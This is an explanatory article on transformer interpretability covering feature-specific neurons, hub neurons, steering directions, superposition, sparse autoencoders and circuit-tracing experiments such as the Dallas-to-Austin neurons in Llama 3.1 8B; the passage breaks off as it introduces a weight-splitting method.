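# Feature-specific neurons, hub neurons and steering directions in transformer language models

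## Neurons, hubs and directions, and how each is tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Almost all current ones are transformers, which pass information through a stack of similar layers. Interpretability researchers try to explain what such a network does from the parts inside it, and they have reported three kinds of structure. Some neurons seem to serve a single feature of the text, for example that it is in French. Other neurons matter for many largely unrelated behaviours. The third kind is a direction, a fixed vector that makes a behaviour more or less likely when researchers add it to the model's internal state.

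Feature-specific neurons, hub neurons and steering directions are easy to confuse because the usual evidence for all three is that disturbing part of the model changes its output. The difference matters when removing a behaviour. Switching off a feature-specific neuron should do little harm to other behaviours, while switching off a hub neuron may do a lot. A steering direction may not correspond to any single neuron that could be switched off.

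No paper seems to present feature-specific neurons, hub neurons and steering directions together as a taxonomy. Several papers sort neurons by how many tasks they serve, and a largely separate literature deals with steering. These three categories are a way of sorting claims, and a claim can fit two of them.

### The residual stream and the feed-forward block

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model, and then updates that vector layer by layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the whole architecture through this running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for multi-layer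 perceptron), works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so with $x$ for the stream at one position, a layer does this:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attn}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FFN}(x)$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies $x$ by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because each block adds its update to $x$, its direct contribution to a logit is a separate term in a sum, if we ignore a rescaling step described below. A researcher can therefore measure how much one block, or part of a block, pushed the model toward a given token.

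The neurons are in the middle of the feed-forward block. Neuron $j$ has an input vector $u_j$ and an output vector $w_j$, each as long as the stream's own vector. The block takes the dot product $u_j \cdot x$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results; the product is large when $x$ points the same way as $u_j$. A nonlinear function $g$ then flattens most negative values to something near zero. What comes out, $h_j = g(u_j \cdot x)$, is the neuron's activation. The block's output is the sum over all its neurons of activation times output vector:

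$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_j h_j w_j$$

Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector, and the input determines only how much of it is added. In Llama models, which Meta releases with open weights and which many experiments in this area use, each neuron has two input vectors, and the block multiplies the two results together. The sum above stays the same. It has many terms. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or 14,336 per layer.

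The nonlinearity $g$ gives some reason to look at these numbers one at a time rather than at mixtures of them. Without $g$, the block would compute only $xW_1W_2$, and one could rotate the hidden layer by a matrix $O$ and then undo the rotation, giving $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$. The output would be identalthough every hidden coordinate held a different number, so no single coordinate could mean much. Because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, the rotation can no longer be undone this way. Researchers therefore say that the hidden layer has a privileged basis. This makes it more plausible that an individual neuron means something, but doesn't guarantee it. The argument largely doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no such nonlinearity acting on its coordinates.

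### What the three terms mean

A *feature* is a property of the input or upcoming output that the model's activations track, such as a plural subject or a line of Go code. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) add that most humans should be able to recognise the property, but acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of a feature.

A *feature-specific neuron* is a neuron whose activation and causal effect are both largely limited to one feature or one step of a computation. The definition requires both because a neuron can fire only on French text without affecting the model's predictions there.

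A *hub neuron* matters for many unrelated behaviours. Some work instead uses the term for a unit with very many connections to other units. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of cell biology rather than language, is an example of this second usage. It traces 4,065 learned features and finds a median of 284 edges per feature, with 72 features having more than 1,000 edges each. The paper suggests that these 72 are computational bottlenecks. They may be, but an edge count alone doesn't show it, since many redundant edges can have little combined effect. A separate experiment is needed to test whether removing a highly connected unit harms many functions.

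Importance across behaviours is also a matter of degree, and papers divide it differently. Shilov and colleagues call a neuron "always on" if it ranks among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. The label refers to rank and does not mean that the neuron fires constantly. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, groups neurons by how many of its four tasks they are important for. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as shared if it ranks high in two or more cognitive domains. A neuron could easily meet that last standard but rank among the most important on far fewer than 20% of prompts.

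A *steering direction* is a vector $v$ that a researcher multiplies by a number $\alpha$ and adds to the model's activations, usually in the residual stream, to make a behaviour more or less likely. The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ shifts the activations in the opposite direction. The definition doesn't require the model to use $v$ when no one is steering it. Steering can work through a mechanism that the model never uses otherwise, so a successful demonstration is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works than it looks.

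### How neurons and directions connect

The formula for the feed-forward block ties these definitions together. Give $v$ a length of 1. Neuron $j$ adds $h_j w_j$ to the stream, and the part of that which lies along $v$ is

$$h_j (w_j \cdot v)$$

A neuron with an activation of 3 and $w_j \cdot v = 0.2$ moves the residual stream 0.6 along $v$, which is called "writing" along $v$. If $w_j \cdot v$ is zero, the neuron adds nothing along $v$ however strongly it fires.

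Later neurons "read" from the stream through their input vectors. If a researcher adds $\alpha v$ upstream of neuron $k$, the neuron's input becomes

$$u_k \cdot (x + \alpha v) = u_k \cdot x + \alpha (u_k \cdot v)$$

so the shift is $\alpha(u_k \cdot v)$. Take $\alpha = 4$ and $u_k \cdot v = 0.5$, and the input rises by 2. Whether the activation moves as well depends on where the input started. A rise from $-5$ to $-3$ leaves most neurons as silent as before, and a rise from $-1$ to 1 switches them on.

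The formula is only approximate, because the model rescales the stream before each block uses it. Llama models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries (RMSNorm). A large $\alpha v$ makes the vector longer, so everything else in it is smaller after the division. Strong steering can therefore weaken the input to neurons whose input vectors are unrelated to $v$, which is one plausible reason it degrades a model's output in general.

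Switching off neuron $j$ removes $h_j w_j$ from the stream, which is the same as adding $-h_j w_j$. Every neuron's output vector $w_j$ is therefore also a steering direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) adds $\alpha h_j^{\max} w_j$ to the stream, where $h_j^{\max}$ is the neuron's highest activation in a multilingual corpus. The paper calls $w_j$ "the steering vector associated with neuron j".

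The reverse does not hold, because a feed-forward block usually has several times more neurons than the stream has coordinates, so many different combinations of neurons can add up to the same $v$. Attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, can also write along $v$. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) measures this with the same kind of dot product, between the heads' activations and the direction for a given language. The same head contributed most for all four languages, with values of 18.61 for Chinese and 20.82 for French. Many components can write to and read from the same direction, whereas a neuron is a single component with its own weights at a fixed place in the model.

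### Two toy examples

The numbers here are invented, and serve only as illustrations.

Suppose researchers switch off one neuron at a time and measure the damage to four behaviours. Neuron A gives (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and neuron B gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The total damage is 0.8 in both cases, so a ranking by total importance would put them level. To count how many behaviours a neuron effectively serves, square the sum of the effects $e_i$ and divide by the sum of their squares:

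$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

Neuron A gives 0.64/0.64 = 1 behaviour, and neuron B gives 0.64/0.16 = 4. A neuron with effects (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0) would score 1.28, because it mostly affects one behaviour and slightly affects a second.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, a neuron with effects of (0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) also scores 4, although it has almost no effect on any of the behaviours and is not a hub. Researchers therefore need to check first that the effects exceed those of random neurons. Second, the score depends on which behaviours are chosen. If all four were forms of subject–verb agreement, a neuron that tracks only plural subjects would also score 4.

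In the second example, five neurons each write 0.2 along $v$, for a total of 1.0, and a later part of the model requires at least 0.5 to produce the right word. Removing one neuron leaves 0.8 and removing two leaves 0.6, so the model still produces the right word. Removing a third leaves 0.4, and the model no longer produces it.

Someone who tested these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Someone who tested all five together would find that the group is necessary and that any three of them are enough. Someone who tested the direction by adding $-0.6v$ would see an effect in one step, because this is equivalent to removing three neurons. The numbers in this example are made up, but Shilov and colleagues report this sort of redundancy, which they call "redundant voting", in a group of six real neurons.

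### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A model probably needs far more features than it has neurons, too many for each to have its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *monosemantic* if it activates for exactly one feature and *polysemantic* if it activates for several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

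The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is $-0.5$. When only the first feature is present, reading along its arrow gives 1 and reading along each of the others gives $-0.5$. A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero then removes the error. When the first two features occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. A model can tolerate this interference if features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

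Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Bricken and colleagues show that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token correctly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires for both. A model may also have few enough features to give each its own neuron and still store them along directions that do not line up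 with its neurons.

Much of the early evidence from full language models comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who used *sparse probing*. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's activations, and a sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it finds the single neuron that best predicts a feature. The team probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

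Results from the early layers matched what superposition predicts. Many single neurons seemed to distinguish the phrase "social security" almost perfectly from uses of either word without the other. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. But summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the three had few other triggers in common.

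"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports neurons in the middle layers that looked monosemantic, including one for French. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the model's loss on text with that neuron's feature and left the loss on other text almost unchanged. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, with about 524,000, the increase was 0.2%, which is hard to interpret without a control.

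Gurnee and colleagues were cautious about calling even the French neuron "monosemantic", because it also fires on French names in English text, and no sample of ordinary text can rule out a very rare second trigger. On closer inspection, neurons that seemed to mark athletes in particular sports fired for anything related to the sport, except the supposed hockey neuron, which looked more like a neuron for Canada.

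Researchers still debate how common polysemantic neurons are and how much they get in the way. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread and as a basic obstacle to explaining neurons. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of plain neurons can be about as small as circuits made of learned features. Both can be right, because a neuron may respond to a dozen things across a corpus while only one of them comes up in a given task.

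### Where directions come from

The simplest recipe for a steering direction is a difference of means. Collect prompts that show a property and prompts that do not, run the model on both sets, and record the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position. Average each set and subtract:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

In a stream with only two coordinates, if the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), then $v$ is (3, $-1$). Researchers often scale the result to length 1 so that $\alpha$ alone sets the strength. Besides adding $\alpha v$, they can delete the direction by replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot v)v$, which leaves the stream with no component along $v$.

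The choice of contrast set largely determines what $v$ represents, because the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, wanted or not. If the prompts with the property are also longer or angrier, $v$ will partly represent length or anger. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem for probes. A probe trained to distinguish politicians from random words may be detecting people in general, and training it on politicians and other people instead still leaves the possibility that it detects anything political.

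Their method also shows how similar finding neurons is to finding directions. To narrow down the candidates for a probe, Gurnee and colleagues ranked hidden-layer neurons by the difference in average activation between the two classes. Finding a direction involves the same subtraction on the residual stream, but uses all the entries of the result instead of only the few largest.

A second source of directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

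$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here each dictionary entry $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is its activity, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activity, so most entries are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and closely studied a dictionary with 4,096 entries. Many entries were easier to interpret than the neurons. When a dictionary describes the hidden layer, as theirs does, each entry is a pattern over neurons. The block turns a pattern with weights $d_{ij}$ into the stream direction $\sum_j d_{ij} w_j$.

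An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and the leftover error can affect the model's output while having no interpretation. Shilov and colleagues also object that SAEs are trained to reproduce activations, which is different from capturing the computation. A dictionary entry is a hypothesis about what the model uses, and one way to test it is to steer with the entry. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe this as routine for both dictionary entries and probe directions.

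### The tests a claim needs

*Activation selectivity* is the test that takes the least effort. Researchers run the model over varied text and record when the neuron fires or, for a direction, when $x \cdot v$ is large. Precision is the share of firings in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the neuron fires. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or responds to a broader feature than the one in the label. Summary scores can overstate selectivity. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for the titles of academic papers that scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines precision with recall, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in a random sample of text to lower the score noticeably.

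*Ablation against random units* tests for cause. Researchers set a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and compare the outputs. Zero is simpler but can put the network in a state that it never meets in normal use. Shilov and colleagues measure the change by KL divergence, which for the original next-token probabilities $p$ and the altered ones $q$ is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

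and equals zero when the two distributions are identical. A group of neurons is *necessary* if removing it makes this number large. It is *sufficient* within certain layers if the number stays small when researchers keep the group and remove the other feed-forward neurons in those layers. (Shilov and colleagues leave the always-on neurons in place for this.) Sufficiency means nothing unless the layers matter to begin with. If deleting the layers outright changes nothing, then any group passes, even an empty one, and so Shilov and colleagues test for that separately.

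Arora and colleagues use a related pair of measures for a circuit $C$, meaning a small set of units that is supposed to account for a behaviour. They take a score $m$, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents", and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ comes from the intact model, $m(C)$ from the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ from the model with every unit under study ablated. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit itself ablated and the rest kept. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

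Each of these measurements needs to be compared with the same measurement on an equal number of random neurons. These should come from the same layers and preferably have similar typical activations, because removing a neuron that hardly ever fires does no harm. For a direction, the control is a random vector with the same norm.

Papers most often omit *effects on unrelated behaviours*, and the distinction between feature-specific neurons, hubs and directions depends on them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* is a good example of how to measure these effects. It ablates the neurons picked for one task and measures performance on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of its 46 tasks. Ablating language neurons disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The 20.4% disruption alone would be equally consistent with the neurons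 being hubs.

Deciding what counts as unrelated takes judgement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that all six of its tasks share. One directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in a task that requires picking the right name. The head seems to attend to whichever tokens a task depends on, a general function that many tasks need. A hub neuron might also turn out to have a single function.

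Testing on *held-out data* guards against results that are due to luck. When researchers pick the best few of several hundred thousand neurons on one set of prompts, some will merely fit those prompts. Arora and colleagues choose their neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluate on 40 others. Shilov and colleagues search 10 million prompts and test on another 10 million. In both cases the new data come from the same source as the old (the same sentence templates or the same mix of web text), so success shows that the result isn't an accident of the sample, but is weaker evidence that it holds for other kinds of text.

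The tests separate the three structures as follows.

| Claim | Result that would single it out | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-specific neuron | Ablation harms one behaviour far more than random neurons do, and harms the others no more than random neurons do | Similar harm to unrelated behaviours |
| Hub neuron | Ablating this one neuron harms many unrelated behaviours, and random neurons from the same layer do not | The harm stays within tasks that share an obvious step |
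| Steering direction | Adding $v$ changes the behaviour, a random vector of equal length does not, and the effect survives when researchers hold any single neuron at its unsteered value | Holding one neuron fixed cancels the effect |

The test in the last row can miss redundant neurons, as in the five-neuron example. If a handful of such neurons carry the effect of $v$, holding them fixed one at a time will cancel none of it, so they have to be tested as a group.

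### Three things that papers call a neuron

Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for the direct output of an elementwise nonlinearity, in practice the hidden-layer activations $h_j$. They use "unit" or "dimension" for single values anywhere else. Many papers use "neuron" more loosely, and it can also mean one coordinate of an attention head's output or of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues, who specify which they mean, use "neuron basis" for the MLP activations, the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream.

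Results depend on whether the circuit is built from MLP activations or MLP outputs. In Arora and colleagues' grammar experiments, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built with the same attribution method from outputs, which have the same coordinates as the residual stream. Someone who had looked only at the outputs would have concluded that neurons are a poor unit for explaining the model.

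A hub, meaning a unit that matters for many behaviours, is much less surprising if it is a coordinate of the residual stream than if it is a hidden-layer neuron, because every block in the model adds to every coordinate of the stream. And since the stream's features are only weakly tied to its coordinates, a "neuron" there is better thought of as one direction among many that happens to point along an axis.

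## Neurons that link a city to its state and capital

Arora and colleagues traced circuits of hidden-layer neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They first used subject–verb agreement, which has a standard benchmark, to count how many neurons a behaviour needs. They then studied what individual neurons contribute, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a person would answer by thinking first of Texas and then of Austin. Rescaling a single neuron was enough to change the model's answer to most of these questions.

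### Counting the neurons behind subject–verb agreement

The benchmark uses four sentence templates. The simplest is a bare subject ("The parents"), and another adds a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). The other two use a relative clause, with the missing verb either inside it ("The athlete that the managers…") or after it ("The athlete that the managers like…"). Each sentence is paired with a version that changes the subject's number, such as "The parent" for "The parents".

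For each template, the team scored every neuron on the 300 training pairs and kept the $k$ highest scorers as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on the 40 held-out pairs, setting ablated neurons to their average activations. As an invented example, suppose the model favours "are" over "is" by 5 logits when intact and by 1 logit when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 4.6 logits, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives a difference of 1.4 logits, the circuit's completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1, where lower is better.

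A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice toward the size of such a circuit. The attention blocks keep running throughout, so the circuit is not everything the model needs to make a verb agree.

Circuits of activations are a hundred times smaller than circuits of block outputs, probably because of the down-projection, the matrix that turns hidden activations into an update to the residual stream. An active neuron $j$ adds $h_j w_j$ to the stream, where $h_j$ is its activation and $w_j$ is its column of the down-projection. This column generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the stream, so keeping the neuron's contribution takes one number before the down-projection and potentially thousands after it, each mixed with contributions from other neurons.

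The distribution of scores fits this account. Scores for activations varied more and had more outliers than scores for outputs, so a few top-scoring activations accounted for more of the total effect. High-scoring activations were also spread more evenly across the model's layers, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

### How RelP scores a neuron

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, and ablating them one at a time would be slow, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients instead. If a neuron's activation is $v(x)$ on the original sentence and $v(x')$ on its partner, a rough estimate of its effect is the difference between the two values multiplied by the slope of the logit difference $m$ with respect to that activation. Because the slope changes between the two values, the usual remedy is Integrated Gradients, which averages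 the slope over several points between them. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which took ten backward passes. Circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

They closed the gap with RelP, a method that they developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025), whose name for it they kept. RelP takes the slope from a replacement model, a version of the network made linear around the current input:

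$$\text{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial\, m(M_{\text{replacement}}, x)}{\partial v}$$

The replacement model fixes the RMSNorm divisor, the attention weights, and part of the neuron's nonlinearity at their values on that input. Llama's nonlinearity is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. At $z = 2$, $\sigma(z)$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is more than the output. With $\sigma(z)$ frozen, the slope is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives exactly the output, 1.76.

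Llama's neurons need one more correction because each multiplies two values read from the residual stream. If the values are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but crediting each with its value times its gradient gives a total of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so the credits again add up to the output.

This takes a single backward pass. The linear model serves only to rank neurons, and all the ablation tests run on the original network. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons, roughly the size of SAE circuits, reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks.

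The main result held in several variations. When the team removed the partner sentences and measured each neuron against zero instead, activations still gave smaller circuits than the alternatives. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, activations had the same large advantage over outputs, and neurons were competitive with SAE features.

RelP's own advantage is less general. It had the same average error (0.08) as an older, simpler gradient method on a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

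A circuit of 200 neurons is small by this benchmark, but it can still be complicated because the connections between its neurons may be dense. When the team also traced connections, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%.

The neurons are often interpretable. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, they found middle-layer neurons that track whether the subject is singular or plural. One of them, L17/N4140 (neuron 4,140 in layer 17), fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in very late layers and tracked the form of the coming verb. The model thus seems to determine the subject's number early and carry that information to where the verb goes.

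But the highest-scoring neuron in that list, L30/N11158, activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A Llama neuron's activation can be strongly negative because it is the product of two values computed from the neuron's input, so positive and negative activations can correspond to different things. The team marks the sign with "+" or "−" after the neuron's number and describes each sign separately. Many of these neurons contribute to agreement but are not specific to it.

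### Tracing Dallas, Texas and Austin

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to answer the Dallas question, using features that a separate network learned. Arora and colleagues tested whether plain neurons in a different model would show the same steps. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta tuned for chat, and wrote 50 questions of the same form about different cities. They began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token would be the answer.

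This experiment used no partner sentences. RelP scored each neuron by its contribution to the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens, and the team kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that total. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

They then picked 23 neurons by hand for their "particularly meaningful descriptions". The descriptions came from earlier work by Choi and colleagues (2024). For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and another model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each one. The candidate that gave the most accurate predictions became the neuron's description.

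The 23 neurons fell into six clusters that matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found. To test a cluster, the team multiplied its neurons' activations by a number $\alpha$ between −4 and 4. A value of 1 changes nothing, 0 switches the neurons off, and negative values reverse the sign of their activations.

| Cluster | Neurons | Layers | Did rescaling change the top prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
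| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

Suppressing the two neurons in the Texas cluster gave the most informative result. The model still answered with a state capital, but of another state. The suppression had apparently removed the information about which state the question concerned and left the rest of the task intact. This is much easier to explain if the model identifies the state as a separate step than if it goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" by association.

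Rescaling the State cluster didn't change the top prediction, even though all six neurons had passed the attribution threshold. Other neurons may carry the same information, as in the five-neuron example earlier, or the general concept of a state may be unnecessary once the model has represented Texas. The probabilities may also have shifted without moving another token into first place. A high attribution score and a fitting description therefore don't guarantee that rescaling a cluster will change the top prediction.

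The five successes also call for caution. For each cluster, the team reported the result at one value of $\alpha$ chosen from a wide range, which makes it easier to find some change. At $\alpha = -4$, a neuron's activation is four times its usual size with the sign reversed, which may rarely happen on ordinary text. The team also did not compare these clusters with random ones of the same size. The direction of the changes is better evidence than the fact that something changed, because the outputs moved in the way expected from each cluster's label.

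### One neuron on fifty questions

These results all come from one prompt. To check whether a neuron plays the same role across prompts, Arora and colleagues took L23/N8079−, the neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" cluster, and rescaled it alone on all 50 questions. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question.

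In most of the examples, rescaling this neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model still reached the intermediate answer, the state, but did not map it to the capital. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model maps states to their capitals internally and that this neuron takes part in the mapping.

This is strong evidence that the neuron matters to the task. The same intervention worked on many cities, using a modest range of $\alpha$ that included plain ablation. It also produced a specific wrong answer, whereas general damage to the model would more likely have produced a mixture of errors. By contrast, in another case study, on antonyms in nine languages, the team found no single neuron for the relation "opposite of".

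How *specific* the neuron is remains unclear. Every question in the set asks for a state capital in the same wording, so the neuron could be doing any of several jobs:

- retrieving the capital of a given US state;
- promoting capital cities in general, including foreign ones;
- promoting the answer to a two-step question over the intermediate result.

Some easy follow-up questions would help distinguish these possibilities. "What is the capital of Texas?" removes the step from city to state, "What is the capital of France?" involves no state, and "What is the largest city in the state containing Dallas?" keeps two steps without asking for a capital. None of the experiments in the paper or its appendices rescales this neuron, or any of the other 22, on prompts about something else. The appendices cover addition, antonyms and guesses about a user's gender, but the team traced separate circuits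 for those tasks.

Indirect evidence suggests that L23/N8079 isn't a hub. Before analysing their circuits, the team removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every dataset at many token positions, and L23/N8079 was not among them. Its description, which is about the word "is" in mentions of state capitals, also suggests that its activation is near zero on most text. If the description is right, multiplying the activation by $\alpha$ should have little effect on other text.

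That relies heavily on a machine-written description, and several descriptions in the paper's appendices fail to capture what the neuron responds to. One neuron's attribution scores separate sums ending in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. The top examples for another, L19/N12056, show that it has negative activations on plural subjects in English, but its description mentions only "direct references to objects or concepts". One of the two neurons in the Dallas cluster is described as responding primarily to Houston.

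Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions introduces another bias. A neuron that responds to capitals and several other things is less likely to have a clear description, and so less likely to be chosen. The diagram will therefore look tidier than the circuit. This doesn't make the six steps wrong, but the diagram doesn't show what the other 234 neurons do, even though they also passed the attribution threshold.

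L23/N8079 is a good candidate for a feature-specific neuron as defined here. Its effect on one behaviour is well supported, but nobody has shown that it affects only that behaviour.

### Neurons or learned features

The argument for learned features is that a polysemantic neuron's presence in a circuit doesn't show which of its meanings mattered. SAEs are meant to separate these meanings without researchers having to decide in advance what to look for. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, describes SAEs as an imperfect way to find many of a model's concepts. It adds that an explanation must also describe the computations built on those concepts.

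Transcoders address that second need. An SAE reproduces a set of activations, while a transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, using a large set of sparse features. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of many later ones, so a single feature can replace a chain of similar neurons. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the aim as a sparse, readable account of both features and their interactions. Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer features for their version of the Dallas circuit.

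Arora and colleagues reply that neurons were not tested fairly. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from comparing them with the outputs of feed-forward blocks, which are a poor choice of unit. The paper that introduced cross-layer transcoders included neurons as a baseline, but selected them by how active they were instead of tracing them with the gradient method it used for its own features.

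They also point to drawbacks of learned features, including the reconstruction error described earlier. Features can *split*, so that one concept becomes several narrower features, or suffer *absorption*, where a general feature doesn't activate on cases that a more specific one has taken over. Anyone who wants to follow a circuit through training must also fit dictionaries to the changing model, whereas neurons are already part of the model.

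These are good arguments for including neurons as a baseline, but the experiments don't show that neurons are the better unit. The grammar comparison used SAEs for attention outputs, block outputs and the residual stream, but none for the hidden layer that contains the best-performing neurons, so it didn't test how well a dictionary for that layer would do. No experiment compared neurons directly with transcoders. Finding similar clusters in Llama and in Claude shows that both methods can recover the steps, but not which method does it with fewer or clearer parts.

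The benchmark also measures how many units a circuit needs, which is separate from how easy those units are to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe them. A circuit of 200 neurons with several meanings each could be harder to understand than one of 200 features with one meaning each, even if both score the same.

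A smaller experiment includes a random-neuron control, which the capitals study lacks. The blog post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* ranks neurons in Gemma 2 2B by the change in their activation between two prompts times the local gradient, much as in RelP. In one steering test, the top 100 neurons shifted the target logit by 11.06 and flipped the prediction, while random neurons shifted it by 0.05. The author spent about 20 hours on the project and calls it exploratory. The result suggests that gradient-based selection finds neurons with far more influence than random ones, though the test again measured influence on the same behaviour used to select them.

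Arora and colleagues also suspect that newer architectures are making neurons easier to work with. Llama-style neurons, which multiply two readings, may let a model pack in more features while keeping few neurons active, and mixture-of-experts models run only some of their feed-forward blocks on each input. In an older experiment, when Anthropic changed a transformer's nonlinearity to one called SoLU, the share of neurons that people could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%. But according to the summary in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the change may have made some of the remaining features even harder to find, which is a reason for caution about newer architectures too.

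### Splitting a neuron's weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, take a position between the two camps. They still analyze individual neurons but split each neuron's weight vectors into several directions, each with its own meaning. Their method, ROTATE, uses only the weights, without running any text through the model.

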